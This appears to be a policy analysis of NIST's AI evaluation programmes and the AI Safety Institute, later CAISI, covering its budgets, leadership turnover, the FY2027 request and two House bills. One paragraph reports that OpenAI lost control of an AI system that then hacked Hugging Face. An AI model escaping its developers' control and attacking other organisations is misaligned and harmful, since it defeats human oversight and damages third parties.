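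The newest platform, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), opened on 27 July 2026. It is meant to address a common weakness of AI tests, which is that a model can score well because the test questions and answers leaked into its training data. NIST therefore keeps the test data in a closed environment and runs volunteers' models there. Developers can compare their results with those of other models on the same data (NIST, 2026). Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) also notes that the data is not for training models.

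NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a platform that began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add more. For now the platform covers only a small part of what AI systems do, and developers who expect a poor result can choose not to take part.

### Extra duties and the effect of money

In October 2023, a month into FY2024, President Biden issued an executive order that gave NIST more AI work. NIST had to write guidance on generative AI and on the misuse of powerful models, for example to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also had to help set up environments for testing AI systems. An executive order cannot appropriate money, and NIST's laboratories had less funding of their own in FY2024 than the year before.

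Even so, NIST released both the generative AI profile and Dioptra within nine months of the order. It had a head start because the working group and an early version of Dioptra already existed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST kept working on evaluations and testing.

The zero drafts and the Cyber AI Profile came late, but NIST was preparing both during FY2025, when it left a quarter of its AI funding uncommitted. A shortage of staff is a more plausible cause than a shortage of money, though nobody has shown that it delayed a particular document.

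Money probably had more effect on how much NIST attempted. Tabassi told Congress in 2023 that NIST's work was "only a small" portion of the research needed to test and evaluate trustworthy AI. Each quality, such as fairness or security, needs its own measurements, and a system that works well in one setting may be unsafe in another. NIST could publish a general framework with a small staff and many volunteers, but testing systems across these qualities and settings takes far more researchers, data and computing.

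## The AI Safety Institute and its successor

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, fifteen months after the CHIPS and Science Act became law and a few days after President Biden's executive order on AI. The institute was to test advanced AI models and write guidance on their safety. No act of Congress called for the institute. The department set it up inside NIST under the agency's general authority to do research and support standards, which the 2020 AI Act and section 10232 had already applied to AI.

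This made the institute quick to create and easy to change. The law gave it no duties, no permanent director's post and no authorized sum, so a later administration could rename it, redirect it or close it without asking Congress. Its access to AI models depended on companies' cooperation, because no law required them to submit their systems for testing.

### $10 million a year

The institute started on funds NIST already had. The government was running on stopgap funding, and Congress did not pass NIST's regular FY2024 appropriation until March 2024. The institute received $10 million for that year and the same amount in FY2025 and FY2026, the latter two according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). In each year this was about 1.2 per cent of the laboratories' funding, excluding earmarks.

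The Biden administration requested close to $50 million for the institute for FY2025, but the full-year stopgap kept its funding at $10 million. Stopgaps put new offices at a disadvantage because they preserve the previous year's amounts, including any that Congress meant only as a start.

NIST reports that its laboratory account also received $4.3 million from the General Services Administration (GSA) in FY2025 "for IT modernization". The GSA manages the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. This money may have reached the institute, but NIST's entry for it does not mention the institute, so there is no good reason to count it as part of the institute's budget.

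Britain announced a similar institute in the same month and gave it far more money. In 2023 the British government committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute. In 2026 the American body's $10 million was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That ratio implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

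The comparison leaves out NIST's AI research outside the institute, but even NIST's whole AI budget line for FY2026, $56.0 million, was smaller than the British institute's budget.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change, which dropped "safety" from the name, as a break with regulation. CAISI kept the institute's main task of testing advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It concentrated on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and became responsible for assessing foreign AI systems. Lutnick also made it the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested.

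The institute's leadership has changed often. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a new director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI still had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was also its acting director. A larger budget might have helped CAISI recruit scientists, but it would not have prevented the April 2026 firing.

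CAISI's name changed again in autumn 2026. President Trump had told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026). CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The FY2027 budget request and the bills before Congress predate the change.

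### More work, fewer published results

CAISI's workload grew in 2026 while its budget stayed the same. In its FY2027 request, NIST described "rapidly expanding demands" on the center and wanted it to lead US testing of commercial AI systems, analyse the most advanced Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and track AI progress worldwide. CAISI also has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced systems before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

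In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of an AI system, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The next day, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that the incident "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". In September, President Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not explained how it will check whether they do so.

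In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had already urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

Control of CAISI has also been moving towards the White House. Around April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

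Critics of the arrangement worry that political officials could alter or suppress test results to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and a better-funded testing centre that published nothing would be of limited use to the public, though it could still help the government and the companies whose models it tested.

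### The FY2027 request

For FY2027 the White House asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million. The $11 million is NIST's figure, slightly higher than the $10 million Congress named for FY2026. Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations, which NIST linked to "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

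The money would create 34 positions, including 14 for AI research scientists, research engineers and evaluation scientists, and two for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. Salaries and benefits would account for only about $5 million of the increase in the first year, partly because NIST expected to need time to fill the posts. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, other outside services and equipment. If the existing $11 million supports staff at a similar cost per position, CAISI can employ only about 23 people.

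NIST also set targets for published evaluations of advanced AI models:

| | FY2027 | FY2028 | FY2029 | FY2030 | FY2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Published reports don't fully measure CAISI's output, because the government would probably keep some findings about weapons secret. Still, NIST chose this measure to justify the increase, a few months before members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. Meeting even the lower target of four reports a year now depends on a decision to resume publishing, which costs little.

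Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations (2026), in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, urged House appropriators in April to raise funding for both NIST and CAISI. The signatories included universities, advocacy groups and the software company Workday. They argued that reliable tests would build public trust in AI and help American companies compete, but did not propose a figure.

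Congress has not decided whether to fund the increase the White House requested for CAISI. The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $4 million less than the White House requested, so CAISI could get its full increase only if other programmes took cuts at least as deep as those the White House proposed. The Senate Appropriations Committee included AI among the research fields its bill would support at NIST and two other science agencies.

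Under the current stopgap, CAISI began the fiscal year without the extra $16 million, and another stopgap would delay a decision into 2027.

### Did the shortfall starve the institute?

NIST's laboratories received far less than the CHIPS and Science Act authorized, and the AI Safety Institute received very little. The laboratories' shortfall was not necessarily the reason for the institute's limited funding.

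This argument has some merit. When a laboratory budget doesn't grow, money for each new task has to come from an old one. Laboratory funding fell in the institute's first year, and for FY2027 the White House proposed increasing CAISI's funding while cutting other research. If Congress had provided the full authorized amount for FY2025, the laboratories would have had $264 million more, which is over five times what Biden requested for the institute.

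But the Act reserved none of that money for AI, and Congress set its funding ceilings before the institute existed. The table shows what the institute would have received, in millions of dollars, if it had kept the same share of a fully funded laboratory budget.

| Fiscal year | Received | With fully funded laboratories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| 2025 | 10.0 | 13.1 | 3.1 |
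| 2026 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 4.2 |

On this assumption, the shortfall cost the institute and CAISI about $9.5 million over three years, nearly a year's budget. But even $14.2 million in FY2026 would have been only about half of what the White House requested for the following year, and less than a fifth of the British institute's budget.

The wording of the FY2026 explanatory statement is stronger evidence that Congress chose the low figure. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement set a minimum for all of NIST's AI work but a maximum for CAISI. More money for the laboratories as a whole would not have raised that maximum. NIST's AI line grew by $5 million that year, but Congress left CAISI's figure where it had been since FY2024.

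The AI money that NIST left uncommitted in FY2025 exceeded the institute's entire annual budget, so a lack of money in the wider AI programme did not limit the institute that year.

The FY2027 request also suggests that the laboratory total does not determine CAISI's funding. The White House asked for 43 per cent less than the authorized amount for the laboratories but more than twice the previous budget for CAISI.

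The shortfall probably made it harder to fund the institute generously, especially in FY2024, when NIST had to fit a new office into a shrinking budget. It explains a few million dollars a year of the gap between CAISI's budget and what its supporters want. The rest comes from decisions about CAISI itself and Congress's failure to pass a regular budget for FY2025.

### Bills to put CAISI into law

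Two House bills would give CAISI the legal basis it lacks. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, has advanced further. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the other, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8516, with Obernolte in April. It covers many other subjects, from deepfakes to AI education, and is not among the ten bills listed in the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

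The table compares H.R. 8516 as introduced with the version of H.R. 9363 in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for the June vote.

| | H.R. 9363 | H.R. 8516 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized funding | $20 million a year, FY2027 to FY2032 | $10 million, FY2027 only |
| Duration | Five years from enactment | Six years from enactment |
| Director | Commerce Department must appoint one within three months | NIST's director or someone the director chooses |
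| Special hiring | Up to 15 experts for the center | Two more years for NIST's existing authority |
| Power to regulate companies | None | None |
| Progress | Approved by the House Science Committee | Referred to seven committees |

Under H.R. 9363, the center would test American AI systems through voluntary agreements, assess systems from rival countries and help NIST's laboratories develop standards. Its director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. H.R. 8516 would require NIST to set up the center only if Congress funded it. That bill also calls for a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups to advise on gaps in the center's work.

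Supporters have a good case that a legal basis would make CAISI more stable, because an administration could no longer abolish it or change its basic duties by announcement. The hiring provision in H.R. 9363 also addresses a practical problem. Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July that experts who can test AI models easily earn more in private companies. The highest salary in CAISI's FY2027 request is $169,279, while the bill would let the Commerce Department pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns. NIST's existing authority for such posts covers all its technical fields and expires in August 2027.

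The main dispute is over money. Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the center would need. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 experts. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher amount but did not want the question to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million. Kratsios agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

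The $20 million ceiling is also $7 million below the White House's FY2027 request. CAISI currently has no ceiling of its own in law, so the bill could make the full request harder to pass, because members could object to an appropriation above the new limit. The $10 million in H.R. 8516 would be a bigger obstacle. A higher ceiling would remove this problem but still wouldn't guarantee any funding.

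Either bill may also have limited effect. Companies could still refuse to take part in tests. H.R. 9363 lets the director decide whether to publish evaluations, so it would not require CAISI to resume its public reports. It does require the center's publications to go through NIST's normal review where practicable, which might offer some protection against political editing. H.R. 8516 goes further by providing confidential channels for staff and outsiders to report breaches of scientific integrity.

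Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would give CAISI a legal basis, set new rules for advanced models, and override many state AI laws. This would tie the CAISI proposal, which has unanimous committee support, to a much more contentious one.

AI legislation had stalled by mid-September, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. That Congress will have a new Democratic majority after the November elections, according to Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026).
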